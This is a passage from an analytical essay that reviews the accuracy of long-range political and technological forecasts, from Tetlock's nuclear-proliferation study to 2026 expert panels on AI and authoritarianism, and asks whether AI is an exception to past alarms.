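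Their later paper scores some forecasts from the same project that reached 25 years ahead. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also gave probabilities for changes to borders, including successful secessions. Each answer's score was the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 90 percent scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

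| Subject | Specialists' average score | Other participants' average score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly better than others at forecasting it, even 25 years ahead. When they gave an event more than a 50 percent chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage in their own field, and errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about proliferation as forecasts looked further ahead. Both groups still beat the base rate for borders, so long-range political forecasting was not hopeless.

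This gives modest support to the pattern in the table, where writers predicted weapons more accurately than governments. A country's decision to build a bomb is political too. Tetlock and colleagues also warn that the samples were small, that people answered about one question a minute, and that the project deliberately chose things that change slowly. The claims in the table were much harder to get right than the project's questions, since most concerned political orders that nobody had ever seen.

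In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the proliferation specialists gave 11 percent and the others 18 percent. No one used one, so the specialists scored better, though a nuclear war would have reversed the ranking. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40 and 42 percent, so even after half a century without nuclear war, neither group thought the danger Einstein described was over.

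Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for forecasts of ten years or more that he could score on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that he could learn little from past forecasting exercises. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and it was slightly too high. A 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 is harder to score, because the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or millions.

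Two of Muehlhauser's other complaints apply to the claims about political orders. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and no forecast in the table came with a numerical probability. Reviewers also seldom had a simple method to compare the forecasts with. An obvious one here is to predict every time that several political orders will survive, which would have been right for all ten requirement claims.

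Another approach is to start from a technology instead of from forecasts, as *A Retrospective Technology Assessment* (1979), edited by Vary Coates and Bernard Finn, does with the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. This avoids collecting only the predictions that later became famous. Some selection remains, because historians are more likely to choose a cable that worked than the one of 1858, which failed within weeks.

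### What forecasters expect from AI

Some recent panels avoid the worst of these problems by asking precise questions and recording probabilities. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters (forecasters with unusually good records) how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classifies two as authoritarian, China and Russia. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected little change.

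The experts were more worried about a world in which AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the median expert gave roughly a 25 percent chance that at least four of the ten countries would be authoritarian, and a 5 percent chance that five or more would be. Even with AI that capable, the experts forecast only a tendency toward authoritarianism, and thought it more likely than not that most of the largest democracies would remain democratic.

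Some evidence suggests that such forecasts are too gloomy. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Andrew Little examined predictions that political scientists had made for Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy. On average, they gave 69 harmful events a 45 percent chance of happening, but only 22 percent happened. The forecasts were still informative. Of the 40 events that the median expert rated below 50 percent, only one happened, compared with 13 of the 16 rated above 75 percent.

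If the AI experts exaggerated to the same degree, their 25 percent would fall to about 12 percent. That is only a rough guide, because Little studied short-term events in one country and the two panels consist of different people. Surprises also tend to cluster. A single crisis could damage several democracies at once, and a panel that had looked too pessimistic for years would then appear to have underestimated the danger.

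The 2026 panel also shows how much the wording of a question matters. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because the company had already released them, but someone who had predicted only that governments would "take control of AI" could have claimed success.

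Experts also disagree about which events would concentrate AI in a few hands. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 survey, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 53 percent said that a conflict between the United States and China would do so, and 43 percent said that a binding treaty would. More than 65 percent thought that a major open release or a computing coalition of poorer countries would spread AI more widely. Nobody can test these opinions about causes yet, but they imply that much depends on decisions governments and companies have still to make.

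### Whether AI is an exception

The best reason to discount the historical record is that AI may replace people's labour and judgement, which no technology in the table could do. People would then lose the bargaining power they had as workers and soldiers. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, a pilot index of how vulnerable countries are, lists the inequality that results when AI replaces workers as one of five pathways towards authoritarianism.

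Some of the earlier claims failed because people such as colonial subjects and Soviet factory managers would not cooperate. If machines did their work, that obstacle would shrink, so democracy's survival through the age of factories is fairly weak evidence about what would happen in a fully automated state.

Other claims failed because the people who made them had overlooked an alternative, such as lasting nuclear deterrence or, in Seeley's case, treaties between independent states. That kind of mistake is no less likely if AI replaces human labour. The record is therefore still a good reason to doubt claims that AI leaves only one workable arrangement among states, even if it is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger of automated dictatorship.

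Sceptics reply that people have always thought their own technology was exceptional. ROTEL's *Impacts of the Telegraph*, a textbook chapter, calls this habit "chronocentricity". When the first Atlantic cable opened in 1858, the American journalists Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote that "it is impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist", but the American Civil War began within three years.

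Howard Scott claimed in 1932 that machines were about to replace workers. In 1964 a group of American scientists, economists and activists told President Johnson that computers and automated machines would soon need so little human labour that the government should guarantee everyone an income. The number of Americans with jobs roughly doubled between 1964 and 2000.

Past exaggeration is a reason to check a new claim carefully, but it cannot show that the claim is false. The atomic bomb was exceptional, as its inventors said. The earlier alarms about jobs were wrong because people who lost work to machines moved to tasks that machines could not do, many of which needed language or judgement. AI can already do a good deal of that work, so displaced workers may have fewer jobs to move to. Scott and the 1964 group may have correctly predicted the effects of better machines, even if they were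 wrong about the machines of their time.

Even complete automation would not determine who controls the machines. They might belong to a dictator, to thousands of shareholders or to a public fund, and each would suit a different political order. So the argument that AI is an exception supports the claim that AI makes a particular political order more likely, not that it requires one, and the argument's strength depends on how far automation goes. The share of national income that people earn by working and the number of soldiers and police a government needs would help to measure this, and neither has come close to zero in any large country.
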